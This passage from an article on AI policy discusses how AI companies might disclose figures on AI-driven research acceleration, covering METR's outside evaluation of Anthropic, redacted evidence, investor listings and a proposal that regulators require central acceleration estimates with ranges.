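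There is no sign yet of a general duty to publish these figures. Mother Jones reports that requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. For now, outside evaluators get whatever access a company chooses to give. Anthropic, for example, has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Even a compulsory audit might not improve the calculation's inputs, because an auditor can examine a company's safety practices without publishing its spending on inference.

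Stock-market listings may supply some of the data, as they did for MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic planned to go public in November 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But the split between experiments and inference is less useful to investors than to takeoff modellers.

Companies also have a serious reason for secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. McCandlish argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would make the risks worse. That is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker reason to withhold aggregate figures. If a rival learned what share of Anthropic's research budget goes to inference, it would know that agents are worth paying for, but not how to build better ones.

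If even totals are too sensitive to publish, an outside evaluator can inspect them and publish only a conclusion, as METR did. The public then has to trust the evaluator's judgement. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on the company's cooperation. Critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that METR can act as an independent check.

Regulators could reduce that dependence without forcing companies to reveal any methods, by fixing the baseline period and requiring each company to report its central estimate of acceleration with a range. In August, one of the main indicators in Anthropic's private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".
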